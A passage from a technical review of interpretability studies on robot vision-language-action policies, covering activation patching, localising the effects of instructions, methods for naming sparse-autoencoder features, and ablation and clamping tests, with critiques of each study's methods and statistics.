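ACT is an 80-million-parameter policy that controls two arms from camera images and joint readings and takes no instruction. The researchers injected activations between its two tasks, handing over a cube and inserting one part into another. The main results cover 10 pairs, with an override rate of 0.0% and a 70.0% success rate on the destination task.

The action output was bit-for-bit identical with and without the injection, and the 70.0% is the unmodified policy's success rate on the same ten starting positions. If task A's activations had reached the part of ACT that computes its actions, the output should have changed at least slightly. The patch probably overwrote values that the policy does not use when it runs. For example, ACT has an encoder used only during training, although the paper doesn't say whether the patch was there.

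The 0.0% therefore doesn't show whether language-free policies resist injection, and the appendix acknowledges that ACT provides no evidence on this point. Setting the same activations to zero and checking whether the action changes would have been a simple way to catch the problem.

Masking the part of the image where most of the task takes place did reduce ACT's success rate, from 100% to 10% on the cube task and from 78% to 20% on the insertion task. ACT therefore clearly depends on its image input, but every successful whole-rollout injection in the paper comes from a policy that takes language input.

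### Patching what the action expert reads

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (October 2026) patches an earlier stage, the connections through which the action expert receives information from the vision-language model. The expert must still compute a movement from the patched information, so the experiment cannot simply copy a finished action. The policies are π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2, all of which take language input. The scenes contain 13 pairs of household objects, with each pair in two arrangements.

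Most connections had little effect when patched alone. The table shows how far the strongest patches moved the predicted trajectory towards the other object, averaged over the comparisons in which the target's location changed:

| Policy | Strongest single connection | Strongest three neighbouring connections |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | over 50% | nearly 70% |
| π0.5 | over 35% | over 70% |
| MolmoAct2 | nearly 30% | over 40% |

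The peaks stayed in the same places when the researchers measured displacement in all directions. But patching all the connections except the strongest still had a noticeable effect, so the weaker ones together also matter.

These patches barely moved the arm when the donor's target was a different object in the same place. The connections might carry only a location, or they might carry the scene and the requested object separately and leave the expert to combine them. The arm would barely move in either case, because the patch replaces both the scene and the object, so the expert would still arrive at the same location. To test this, the researchers patched only the image, the noun or the text inside the vision-language model, at the depth of these connections. The shifts were at most 5% of the distance to the other object, whereas patches at the same layers had effects of 42–88% when the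 target's location changed. The policy therefore seems to have combined the object and the scene into a target location by this depth.

Patching the noun in early layers, by contrast, redirects the arm to the object requested in the donor run. Later layers locate that object in the robot's current scene, so the arm does not repeat the donor's movement. This is direct evidence that these policies do more than replay movements, although it covers only the first prediction of each rollout. Once the policy has settled on a location, patching transfers the location instead of the object. This agrees with the claim in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that late activations are spatial, but here the policy computes the location from the current scene.

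To test whole rollouts, the researchers trained MolmoBot with only three of its 36 connections. This version succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated rollouts, compared with 46.9% for the version with all 36, and it needed a third less computation. In a shorter retraining experiment, a policy that kept only layer 24 succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 17.8% for one that kept only layer 12.

Retraining shows that a few connections can be enough, but it doesn't show that the original policy relied only on those, since training can reroute information through the connections that remain. Layer 12 is also a weak control because it comes much earlier, when the vision-language model has done less processing. A layer after the peak would have been a fairer comparison.

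On a real arm, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 rollouts when the expert could read only layers 14–16, and in 64 of 100 when it could read all 18. The standard error of that difference is about 7 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate drop in success rate.

### Locating the effect of an instruction

Wulff and Cangelosi patched the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 to find where a changed instruction affects the predicted action. They sampled 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO-10, a suite of long tasks, and changed each instruction in up to five ways: synonyms, broader terms such as "fruit" for "apple", opposite directions, absent objects and an empty instruction. At each layer, they restored the activation from the original instruction and measured the change in loss.

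Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both policies. It stood out at layer 1 in π0.5 and at layers 3, 5 and 7 in GR00T N1.7. In GR00T, the effects of language were mainly in the first 11 of 32 layers, while in π0.5 they appeared in the earliest layers, around layer 6 and after layer 12.

The locations found in GR00T are more reliable than those found in π0.5, because the full layer-by-layer results use the gradient approximation, which did not match exact patching in π0.5. For reversed directions at four of π0.5's layers, the approximation estimated effects near zero where exact patching found large ones. Exact patching of selected layers still found the strongest effects early on.

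The signs of the effects are harder to interpret. By the paper's formula, a negative value means that restoring the original activation reduced the loss, which is the expected result. But the discussion describes negative values in late layers as surprising and suggests that the changed instruction may have improved the prediction there. The size and location of the effects do not depend on how the signs are interpreted.

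Wulff and Cangelosi see their results as consistent with the finding that fine-tuned VLAs work almost entirely from vision, but the current version of *Not All Features Are Created Equal* does not support such a strong description of π0.5. When the instruction was empty, π0.5's success rate fell from 91.0% to 31.6% on LIBERO-Object and from 92.6% to 5.8% on LIBERO-Goal. The instruction matters most on LIBERO-Goal, where all tasks share one scene and the robot can't tell from the images which task to do.

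The studies agree most closely on where π0.5 reads its instruction. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, goal edits worked at layers 2 and 5 of the vision-language model, after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*, noun patches also worked in early layers and weakened with depth. The action expert then reads the target's location mostly from layers 14–16. Wulff and Cangelosi also found effects of language after layer 12 of the expert, but they found early effects there that did not appear when the expert's connections were patched. These results need not conflict, because Wulff and Cangelosi patched the expert's activations at steps throughout the tasks, while the connections were patched only at the first step.

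The effect of object names is less consistent. In the interface experiments, naming the other visible object redirected π0.5's arm, but *Not All Features Are Created Equal* found no significant change in the final position of the robot's hand when the instruction named a different object. That study used a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, where the scene alone often reveals the task, whereas both objects were equally plausible targets in the interface experiments. Running the two-object comparisons on a π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO would show whether the fine-tuning or the test scenes explain the difference.

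## Naming features without a vocabulary

In a patching experiment, the experimenter knows where the substituted activation came from, such as a scene in which the apple and the banana were swapped. An SAE feature comes with no description, only a direction and a record of when it was active, so researchers have to work out what those moments have in common. In a control policy, the clues are mostly in camera images, movements and the layout of the scene. Most of this work is on VLAs, although several of the methods don't use the language model inside them.

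### Watching the recordings

The most direct method is to watch what was happening whenever a feature was active, as DuPlessie did with Ms. Pac-Man. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, turned this into a procedure for π0.5 and OpenVLA. They used recorded demonstrations from LIBERO and from DROID, a large and varied collection of recordings of real robot arms. For most of their SAEs, they first averaged the activations of all tokens at each step. A labeller then works as follows:

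1. Pick a random demonstration and plot its 50–100 most active features over time, next to the camera images. Look for short peaks at recognisable moments, such as grasps.
2. Search the dataset for the ten demonstrations that activate the feature most strongly, and check whether the peaks come at the same kind of moment.
3. Look at further demonstrations, and leave the feature out if its meaning is still ambiguous.

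Some features are easy to recognise. In layer 5 of π0.5's vision-language model, feature 1129 is active when the robot grasps an object and again when it puts the object down, so it switches on twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. Feature 1902 is active while the arm carries the object and becomes stronger as the arm approaches the goal. In the version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, feature 158 switches on at transitions between stages of a task. It did so 16 times in a recording of a robot moving eight bottles.

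To estimate how common such features are, Swann and colleagues inspected 20 random features from each of six SAEs and judged 95 of the 120 (79%) interpretable. This count is generous because a feature that responds to a single scene also counted as interpretable.

The recordings with the strongest activations can suggest the wrong name. One DROID feature is most active when the robot grasps chess pieces in a particular office, but it also responds, more weakly, to chess boards elsewhere. Someone who watched only the top few recordings would associate it with the office.

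The timing of a feature's activity can also contradict its name. Swann and colleagues describe feature 1381 as active while the robot grasps a lid. It is active in 452 of 2,000 DROID recordings. The instruction mentions a lid in 116 of these, and they say the others include tasks such as opening a pot. But each active period lasts 99% of the recording on average, much longer than a grasp. "A task that involves a lid" would fit the activations better than "grasping a lid".

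### Movement quantities and borrowed words

A computer can match neurons to a robot's movements without a vocabulary or a person watching videos, as long as someone has measured those movements. Policy Dissection, a 2022 method for controllers without language, records each neuron's activity together with quantities such as speed and turning rate. For each quantity, it looks for the neuron whose activity fluctuates at the most similar frequencies. But several quantities often share a rhythm. When a four-legged robot trots, its knee angles, body height and the force on its feet all repeat with every stride, so a neuron that follows one of them may match the others about as well.

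A VLA's language model still has the vocabulary matrix $W_U$, which provides another source of names. In 2025, Häon and colleagues applied this matrix to the directions that individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. According to Swann and colleagues, Häon's team then grouped the directions by meaning, such as "higher" and "lower" or "faster" and "slower". *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that clamping the neurons changed the speed and lifting height of OpenVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. It also lists a physical UR5 arm among the robots the team used.

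The method therefore needs a language model and doesn't work on π0.5's action expert, which has no vocabulary. Even inside the language model, a word association may be left over from pretraining on text. A neuron that promotes "slow" may once have helped complete sentences and may now do something else, or nothing. The steering results show that some of the associations still affect the robot's movement, but each one has to be tested separately.

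### Contrasting tasks with and without a concept

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* starts from a concept and looks for features that go with it. For each feature $f$, the researchers compare its average activation in rollouts of tasks that involve the concept, $\bar{a}_{\text{with}}$, with its average in rollouts of tasks that don't, $\bar{a}_{\text{without}}$. They divide the difference by the standard deviation $s$ and multiply it by the feature's firing frequency:

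$$\text{score}_f = d_f \times \text{freq}_f, \qquad d_f = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{with}} - \bar{a}_{\text{without}}}{s}$$

Here $d_f$ is a standard measure of effect size, and $\text{freq}_f$ is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 that the SAE keeps active. The study used 100–200 rollouts per concept and found features for 79 concepts related to motion, objects and space across five VLAs.

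The score includes frequency because a feature that is rarely among the active 64 has few chances to influence the robot. But this favours common features over specific ones. Suppose one feature's activation differs by 2 standard deviations and the feature is active in 3% of samples, while another's differs by only 0.4 and the feature is active in 50%. The first is a much better sign of the concept, but it scores 0.06 (2 × 0.03) while the second scores 0.20 (0.4 × 0.5).

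The score also ranks features, so one comes first for every concept, however poor the match. Because it compares whole rollouts, it ignores when a feature is active. A feature that responds to the sight of a bowl and one that responds to grasping it can score the same if the robot grasps the bowl in every task that shows one. The paper acknowledges that some of the features it identified encode general movements without a clear meaning.

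### Events in the arm's path

Jin and colleagues use an existing algorithm, Automatic Waypoint Extraction, to pick candidate events from the path of the robot's hand, so neither a person nor the SAE chooses them. The algorithm reduces the path to the fewest points that reproduce it within a set tolerance when joined by straight lines, and each point is a candidate event. If the hand descends to a bowl, lifts it and carries it sideways to a plate, the points fall where the hand changes direction.

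The researchers then group similar events within each task. Grouping by position alone would mix grasps with nearby releases, so they also compare the camera images, the gripper's state and the progress through the rollout. They keep a group only if it occurs in at least half of the task's rollouts.

Finally, they compare each feature's activation around an event with three templates: a short pulse, a step up and a step down. They subtract the feature's average over the window first, so that only the shape counts. With a window of five steps, three features might look like this:

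| Activations | After subtracting the average | Best match |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | None |
| 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 4, −1, −1 | Pulse |
| 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 | −3, −3, 2, 2, 2 | Step up |

For OpenVLA, a vision-language model also described each group of events in a short phrase, but the scores do not depend on these descriptions, so the method could work on a language-free policy. It scores every live feature automatically, and suppressing its highest-ranked features affected OpenVLA more than suppressing those from other rankings.

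Its main weakness is that it misses events that leave the hand's path unchanged, such as the bowl slipping out of the gripper while the hand keeps moving in a straight line. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses a switch to another object if the robot's path stays the same. The requirement that an event occur in half of the rollouts also excludes most accidents. Even a perfect match shows only when a pulse occurs. When the robot grasps a bowl, the hand stops, the fingers close, the bowl fills the wrist camera's view and the next stage of the task begins, so a pulse at that moment could reflect any of these.

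### A list of concepts fixed in advance

A feature's name is more convincing if a test could have shown it to be wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) list the possible names before looking at any feature. Their method, MIND, uses state concepts, which describe the present, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts, which describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every step automatically. On a physical robot, the labels come from the arm's joints, the hand's sensors and the camera images.

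Ahmed and colleagues match a feature to a concept only if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, they choose the one with the highest recall.

Suppose a feature fires 200 times and "gripper closing next" is true at 190 of them, while the concept is true 1,000 times in all. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{190}{200} = 0.95, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{190}{1000} = 0.19$$

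and the feature gets the name. The researchers then apply the same floors to episodes that played no part in choosing it. If the feature fires 50 times there and the concept is true at 30 of them, its precision is 0.60 and they drop the name. On new episodes, they also require firings in at least five of them, with no more than half from any single one.

Features often respond strongly to a few things and weakly to many others. Ahmed and colleagues therefore try four thresholds, counting a feature as firing if its activation exceeds 0, 10, 20 or 30% of its maximum. At the lowest threshold, the feature above might fire 600 times, with the concept true in only 420 of those cases. Its precision would then be 0.70, and it would be named after the concept only at a higher threshold.

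Because the recall floor is low, a name can be broader than what the feature detects. The "gripper closing next" feature has a recall of 0.19, so it misses about four out of five closings. It may respond only when the gripper closes on the rim of a bowl, but it gets the broader name if the list has no concept for that.

The rule was also applied to things that should not get names. The table shows how many concepts had at least one matching unit on new episodes. LingBot-VLA, a policy with an action expert, was tested on lifting a pot with two arms and on pressing a bell. The π0.5 figures cover four LIBERO tasks.

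| Units tested | LingBot-VLA, pot | LingBot-VLA, bell | π0.5, per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 37–39 | 16–23 | 42–53 |
| Single activations | 22–29 | 12–14 | 13–16 |
| Random directions | 14 | 12 | 8–11 |

With shuffled labels, no LingBot-VLA concept had a match, so the names don't come from chance agreement with the labels. But some names are easy to get from a policy's activations, since even random directions yield them. The action expert has to compute the coming movement, and that information is so widespread that many directions carry it. The SAE's advantage on the bell task is small, and it has four times as many features as the layer has activations, which gives it more chances to find a match. Its advantage on π0.5 is much clearer.

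In OpenVLA, no single activation, random direction or feed-forward neuron (the unit that Häon and colleagues used) received a name. The best SAE feature had higher precision than the best neuron for 29 of 30 combinations of concept and layer, and its precision was typically about three times as high. This doesn't invalidate the neurons' word associations, because a neuron can push the arm upwards whenever it is active and still be active in many other situations.

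One concept often has many features. For π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues' failure detector uses 4,425 named features that cover only 31 concepts, an average of more than 140 per concept. The names also depend somewhat on the training run. Two SAEs trained on OpenVLA from different random starts shared 81–83% of their named features, but only 73% of the shared ones had the same name in both.

### Facts that always occur together

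Tests on new episodes cannot distinguish between two names for a feature if both are true at the same steps in those episodes. Suppose a feature fires when the gripper is above a bowl, and the bowl is on the left in every recording. If the gripper moves left only to reach the bowl, "above the bowl" and "on the left" are true at the same steps, so both names have the same precision and recall. More recordings with the same layout would support both names equally.

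If the gripper sometimes visits the left side for reasons unrelated to the bowl, and the feature stays inactive on those visits, that is evidence against the label "on the left". But a narrower description, such as the exact spot where the bowl stands, may still fit as well as "the bowl". A fixed list of concepts can then determine the label by leaving out one of these descriptions. The state concepts that Ahmed and colleagues describe cover the gripper, the phase of the task and contact with objects, so a feature tied to a spot on the table could be named after the object that usually stands there.

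Moving the bowl to the right and putting a cup in its old place would show whether the feature should be named after the bowl or the place. If the feature then fires 50 times, 47 of them above the cup, it tracks the place. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* argues that objects and their training locations vary together in every learned feature, and for that reason it moved from single features to whole-rollout injection. The claim is too broad, since features such as 1129 are active in grasps across many scenes and objects, but the overlap between object and location is a real problem for features named after objects.

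Ahmed and colleagues partly address whether features respond to objects or only to their positions. In π0.5's tests, they moved objects by up to about 13 cm and rotated them by up to 45 degrees, which helps to separate an object from an exact spot but leaves it on the same side of the table. They also checked features named for the object in a particular patch of the image. Features for a basket and for the robot arm each had a precision of 0.92, compared with 0.09 and 0.04 for the position of the patch alone, so these features respond to more than a place in the image. The check does not cover the states and decisions that make up most of the list.

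States and decisions can also be hard to tell apart. In successful rollouts, the gripper usually closes only when it is near the bowl, so "gripper near bowl" and "gripper closing next" occur almost together. Ahmed and colleagues also use failed rollouts to choose names, which helps because the gripper may close too early in them. Some names are still unreliable. On a physical robot that had to put a lid on a pot, features named for holding the lid were briefly active in attempts that never grasped it. This was the main reason the system confused a lid the robot had failed to grasp with one it had failed to place.

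At the last of the ten denoising steps in π0.5's action expert, the input is already close to the finished action. A feature named "hand closing next" may represent the decision to close the hand, or only the nearly finished command in the input. On the physical robot, 57–59% of the variance in the expert's activations at that step reflected the action it was writing. At the first step, when the input is pure noise, no SAE feature qualified for a name for a concept specific to one action position, although four concepts matched single activations on each of two tasks. In the simulated π0.5, clamping features tended to move the arm along the named axis but in the opposite direction.

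Names based on the outcome of a rollout are even more vulnerable, because failed and successful rollouts differ in many ways at once. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) divides features into those associated more with clean successes and those associated more with a type of failure it calls state hallucination, and records which regions of the scene activate them. Failed rollouts often run until the time limit, so in such a comparison, a feature that simply activates late in a rollout could look like a failure feature. Comparing rollouts at the same step or phase of the task would reduce this problem.

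### Are most features tied to particular episodes?

Swann and colleagues conclude that the large majority of features in VLAs are "memorized", meaning tied to particular demonstrations, scenes or narrow variants of a task. They call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across varied demonstrations. To classify thousands of features, they labelled 15 general and 15 memorized ones by hand for each dataset and fitted a classifier to four statistics. For LIBERO, the result was

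$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The share of demonstrations in which the feature is active is $c$. The other three are averages over those demonstrations: $o$ is the number of times the feature switches on, $a$ its peak activation, and $r$ the length of an active period as a share of the demonstration.

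| Policy and data | Features classified | General | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO, four layers | 7,175 | 188 | 2.6% |
| π0.5, DROID, four layers | 6,649 | 719 | 10.8% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal, five layers | 9,389 | 42 | 0.4% |

The π0.5 figures are for the vision-language model and include its layer 17, whose output never reaches the action expert.

These counts probably underestimate the number of general features. If a feature is active exactly once in every LIBERO demonstration, $o = 1$ and $c = 1$, so the first three terms add up to −0.51. This gives a probability of about 0.38, and the classifier labels the feature memorized unless its activation is unusually strong. Swann and colleagues give the example of feature 1939, which is active near the start of 73% of demonstrations, apparently because it represents the arm's home position. The formula gives it a probability of only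 0.27. They acknowledge that the classifier confuses once-per-episode features with memorized ones. The lid feature has a similar problem, because lids are rare in DROID.

The classifier's accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. It classified all 30 LIBERO examples correctly when the researchers left each one out of the fit in turn. But they had excluded ambiguous features, and their criteria for the labels included three of the statistics that the classifier uses. The test is therefore little evidence of how well the classifier handles borderline cases.

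Swann and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between datasets, where general features are more common in DROID than in LIBERO. This is plausible because DROID is more varied, but each dataset has its own classifier. If a feature is active in half of the demonstrations and switches on 1.5 times in each, with $a$ and $r$ both 0.1, the LIBERO formula gives it a 0.39 probability of being general, and the DROID formula gives 0.61. The difference is reasonable, because a feature's appearance in half of a varied dataset is stronger evidence that it is general than its appearance in half of a repetitive one. Still, some of the rise in general features from 2.6% to 10.8% may come from the classifiers. The OpenVLA figure is harder to interpret, because Swann and colleagues describe the policy as fine-tuned on LIBERO-Spatial but collected its activations on LIBERO-Goal.

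Ahmed and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They attribute it to averaging over tokens and not testing the feature names, and argue that their own method extracts many general features.

The first objection is plausible. π0.5 processes 768 image tokens at each step. If a bowl feature has a strength of 1 on 20 of them and 0 on the rest, it contributes only about 0.03 to the average. The walls, the table and the other objects contribute much more, and together they identify the scene. An SAE trained on such averages may therefore learn one feature per scene more easily than one per object.

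Swann and colleagues tried SAEs without full averaging and found fewer than ten general features per layer, many of them most active on words such as "the" and "and". But they still averaged the 256 patches of each camera image into one vector, so they did not test whether separating the patches would reveal general features for objects.

The objection that the names are untested is weaker. Swann and colleagues checked general features in further demonstrations before labelling them, although by eye and without a fixed threshold. More importantly, the counts come from the four statistics, not the names, so a better test of the names would change the counts only if it changed the 30 labels.

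Ahmed and colleagues' results also do not show that most features are general. In each of three LIBERO suites, between 15 and 31 OpenVLA features kept a decision name at unseen starting positions, and between 13 and 28 kept a state name. Even the two highest counts total only 59 of 16,384 features, or 0.4%, about the share that Swann and colleagues classified as general in OpenVLA. The remaining features could be memorized, or general but representing something not on the list.

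The two studies also measure generality differently. A name that holds at new starting positions of a familiar task may not hold in another task. Ahmed and colleagues also tested OpenVLA on an unseen task, where some names for states and some for decisions still held, but they tested π0.5 only on new layouts of the same four tasks. Swann and colleagues count a feature as general if it is active in most demonstrations, even if it matches no concept with a precision of 0.9.

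I think both findings can be right, because VLAs may have a few dozen features per layer with reliable names, among thousands that are specific or unexplained. The studies differ in too many other ways to show how much the averaging matters. For OpenVLA, Swann and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 features on about 52,000 vectors from demonstrations, while Ahmed and colleagues used 16,384 features and three to four million vectors per suite from the policy's own rollouts. Training SAEs of the same size on the same rollouts, with and without averaging, and applying both criteria to each would show how much the averaging matters.

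*Beyond Task Success* divides general features into "reactive-general" features, which describe the present, such as the robot's current phase, and "predictive-general" features, which provide evidence about what comes next. This distinction could help separate perception from planning, but robot tasks are so repetitive that the present often predicts the future. For example, a feature for carrying a bowl also predicts that the robot will soon put it down.

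### What a fixed list cannot discover

With a fixed list of concepts, researchers can only confirm ideas they already had. Feature 158, which marks transitions between stages, would probably fail Ahmed and colleagues' rule unless the list included "transition". It is active before some grasps, during others and on the way to the goal, so its precision for any one of these would be low.

The wording of a concept also matters. If the list contained "the instruction mentions a lid", the lid feature would have a precision of only 116/452, or 0.26, across the DROID recordings, and would get no name. If the list instead contained "a task that involves a lid", the feature might well get one. A researcher who saw only the first result would conclude that the feature has no clear meaning.

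The gaps in the list also affect how useful the names are. Ahmed and colleagues use the named features to explain why a robot failed, by having a language model turn the record of active concepts into a short note. The notes gave the right type of failure for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, and a simple rule applied to the same record got 16 right. The researchers attribute this to the list, which lacks concepts for some of the phases that distinguish failure types.

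Watching recordings and detecting events are better than a fixed list for finding concepts that nobody expected. Researchers could use these methods to propose additions to the list, then test the new names on episodes they have not yet looked at. Testing a name on the recordings it came from would bring back the problem the fixed list was meant to solve.

None of this requires a policy that uses language, but some details would have to change without it. In OpenVLA and in the physical robot's π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues read many state concepts at the last token of the instruction, where these policies collect information about the scene. A walking controller that receives only joint readings has no such token. For such a controller, researchers could list concepts such as "left foot on the ground" and "about to fall" and use labels from the simulator to test every feature of a layer against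 them.

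## Testing whether named features control behaviour

The name "gripper closing next" can stand for three claims about a feature. The weakest is that the feature fires just before the gripper closes, and recordings are enough to check this. A stronger claim is that the robot needs the feature, so removing it makes tasks fail. The strongest is that the feature controls the gripper, so raising its activation closes the gripper and lowering it keeps the gripper open. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

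All the policies in the following experiments take language instructions. The closest test on a policy without language input used the maze network, where clamping one activation redirected the mouse. However, that activation belonged to an ordinary channel, not an SAE feature.

### Removing one feature at a time

Jin and colleagues edit features by residual write-back, the method described earlier that adds only the change in the SAE's reconstruction. Multiplying the activations of a chosen set $S$ by a factor $\alpha$ gives

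$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\sum_{i \in S} z_i d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes the features, values between 0 and 1 weaken them, and values above 1 amplify them. The edit is proportional to the feature's current activation, so amplifying an inactive feature has no effect.

The researchers chose features in four ways: by how well their activity matched events in the arm's path, by average activation near those events, by average activation over whole tasks, and at random from the remaining live features. They removed one feature at a time for entire rollouts, testing five features per ranking in OpenVLA and three in π0.5. The table shows average success rates.

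| Policy and layer | Unmodified | Event-aligned | Average near events | Average over tasks | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 0 | 96.8% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
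| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 16 | 96.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 0 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.7% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 96.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 89.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event-aligned features matter most, and three of the five account for nearly all of the drop. The size of the edit probably doesn't explain this. Removing the features with the highest average activations should make the largest edit, but it caused a drop of only about 4 points, compared with 19 for the event-aligned features. The timing of a feature's activity therefore seems to be related to its importance in OpenVLA.

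Removing single features from π0.5's vision-language model had little effect. Removing 16 random active features at once did much more harm in early layers. At layer 0, success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.8% to 8.0%, while at layer 16 the same kind of edit had almost no effect on any suite. This may be because late edits reach fewer of the connections to the action expert, as in the reconstruction tests.

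The action expert failed almost completely with every ranking except the random one. The random averages may also hide a few complete failures. At layer 17, the three sets of random features changed success by −23.4, +1.6 and +0.6 points, averaged over four suites. Failure on every rollout in one suite would lower the average by about 24 points, so one of the twelve random features probably stopped the robot completely and the others did little.

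### Why a collapse does not confirm a name

If a robot stops working when a feature is removed, that doesn't show that the feature controls the behaviour it is named after, because the robot may need it for something else. Removing the features with the highest average activations over whole tasks stopped π0.5 just as reliably as removing those that matched events, even though ranking by average activation ignores when the features are active.

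Jin and colleagues also tested whether the effects were task-specific. They took the highest-scoring feature for each of 30 events and suppressed it both in the task that contained the event and in another task. In OpenVLA, success fell by 17.8 points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. In π0.5's action expert, where they reduced the features to 70% strength to avoid total collapse, the drops were 24.0 and 26.9 points. The similar drops across tasks count against names tied to one task, such as "placing the moka pot", but not against a general name such as "grasping", because most tasks involve a grasp.

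Another test compared SAE features with other directions using edits of the same size. At each step, the researchers measured how far reducing an SAE feature to 60% strength would move the activation, then moved the activation equally far along another direction. In π0.5's action expert, success fell from 99.0% to 77.0% with the SAE feature, 79.5% with a principal component and 89.0% with a direction from a random set. The damage therefore depends partly on the direction, but editing the SAE feature did barely more harm than editing the principal component. In OpenVLA, none of these edits had a clear effect, so the evidence for the benefit of event-aligned features in that model comes only from removing features completely.

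The effect of suppressing a feature also depends on how long the suppression lasts. On 12 tasks, suppressing a selected π0.5 feature for the last 10 steps before completion left 83.9% of rollouts successful, and suppressing it for the last 30 left 71.1%. Suppressing it throughout left 16.7%, with two tasks always succeeding and ten always failing. Suppressing it for 30 steps earlier in the rollout, when it was most active, left 58.3%. Suppressing a random feature for the last 30 steps left 91.7%. Even brief suppression of the selected features therefore lowers success, but much of the damage from full suppression builds up over the rollout.

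### Changes in how the robot moves

Small edits are more informative because the robot can still complete its task. Jin and colleagues amplified π0.5 features by 50% and measured how high the robot lifted a bowl. Amplifying one feature raised the maximum height by 6.1 cm on one task, and amplifying another raised it by 7.2 cm on a second task, with no failures. However, they had sampled the first feature at random, so they had not predicted its effect from a name or ranking.

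They then tested feature 21, selected for its activity around events, on 30 new starting positions. Amplifying it by half raised the bowl 0.9 cm higher than making no edit and 2.2 cm higher than amplifying a random feature. Doubling it raised the bowl by only 0.6 cm. For a milk carton, a selected feature worked no better than a random one.

In a test of whether feature 21 could start a lift on its own, the robot received an instruction that did not involve moving objects. The unmodified policy still put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 rollouts. Amplifying the feature reduced the average lift height by 4.1 cm. The feature may adjust the height of a lift already under way, but there is no evidence that it starts a lift.

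The researchers instructed a fine-tuned π0.5 on a physical arm to approach either red or yellow poker chips, and scaled features in its action expert. The clearest effect was at layer 17, where stronger suppression left the hand further from the chips named in the instruction. Effects in earlier layers were noisier. A hand that ends up further from the red chips hasn't necessarily chosen the yellow ones, and the researchers don't claim reliable control over the choice. They also limited the strength of the edits, because strong ones can cause large and unsafe arm movements.

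A separate test used vision-language model directions associated with words for red and yellow. With ten rollouts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random directions.

### When removing a feature changes nothing

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that removing a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the combinations of concept and task tested. In most layers of the action-generating parts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, at least 40% of removals lowered the success rate by 50 points or more. In almost every layer of OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and SmolVLA's action expert, fewer than 10% of removals did so.

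The paper interprets the removals that had no effect as evidence of redundancy, where several features carry the same concept and the others compensate when one is removed. But removing a wrongly named feature would give the same result, because the paper's score can pick a feature that matches the concept poorly, and removing an irrelevant feature should change nothing.

Removing all of a concept's features together would help separate these explanations. If the features are redundant, this should harm the behaviour much more than removing an equally strong group of random features. The closest test was on π0.5's vision-language model, where removing 16 random features at layer 0 lowered performance by about 45 points on average. Removing one lowered it by only 0.7 points, so 16 independent effects would have added up to about 11. Removing features one at a time can therefore miss large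 joint effects. But the 16 features were random rather than all from one concept, so the result does not show that named features are redundant.

Success rate may also be too coarse a measure. In OpenVLA, editing event-aligned features changed the hand's path by 4.5 cm on average even when the robot succeeded with and without the edit, compared with 1.8 cm for random features. None of these edits would change the success rate. A correctly named feature may also represent something the robot doesn't need for the task.

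Other features can compensate for one that is removed, but they don't necessarily cancel one that is raised. So if raising a feature doesn't produce the behaviour it is named after, redundancy is a less convincing explanation than when removing the feature has no effect.

### Clamping features for movements

Ahmed and colleagues clamped features to 1.5 times the highest activation seen in training, at every step of a rollout. For "move up", they measured the share of steps in which the policy commanded upward movement. They ran OpenVLA on tasks that had not been used to train the SAEs or name the features, with six to eight starting positions per suite.

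For 12 of 14 motion concepts, clamping one feature raised the share of steps in the named direction from between 0.00 and 0.25 to between 0.92 and 1.00. For the concepts with a measured distance, the arm ended 5 to 22 cm further in that direction after 20 steps. Clamping other live features to the same multiple of their maximum, or adding a random direction of equal size, never raised the share by more than 0.08 for these 12 concepts. The table shows six of the 14 concepts, including the two exceptions:

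| Suite and concept | No clamp | Chosen feature | Other features | Random direction | All features with the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, move +x | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
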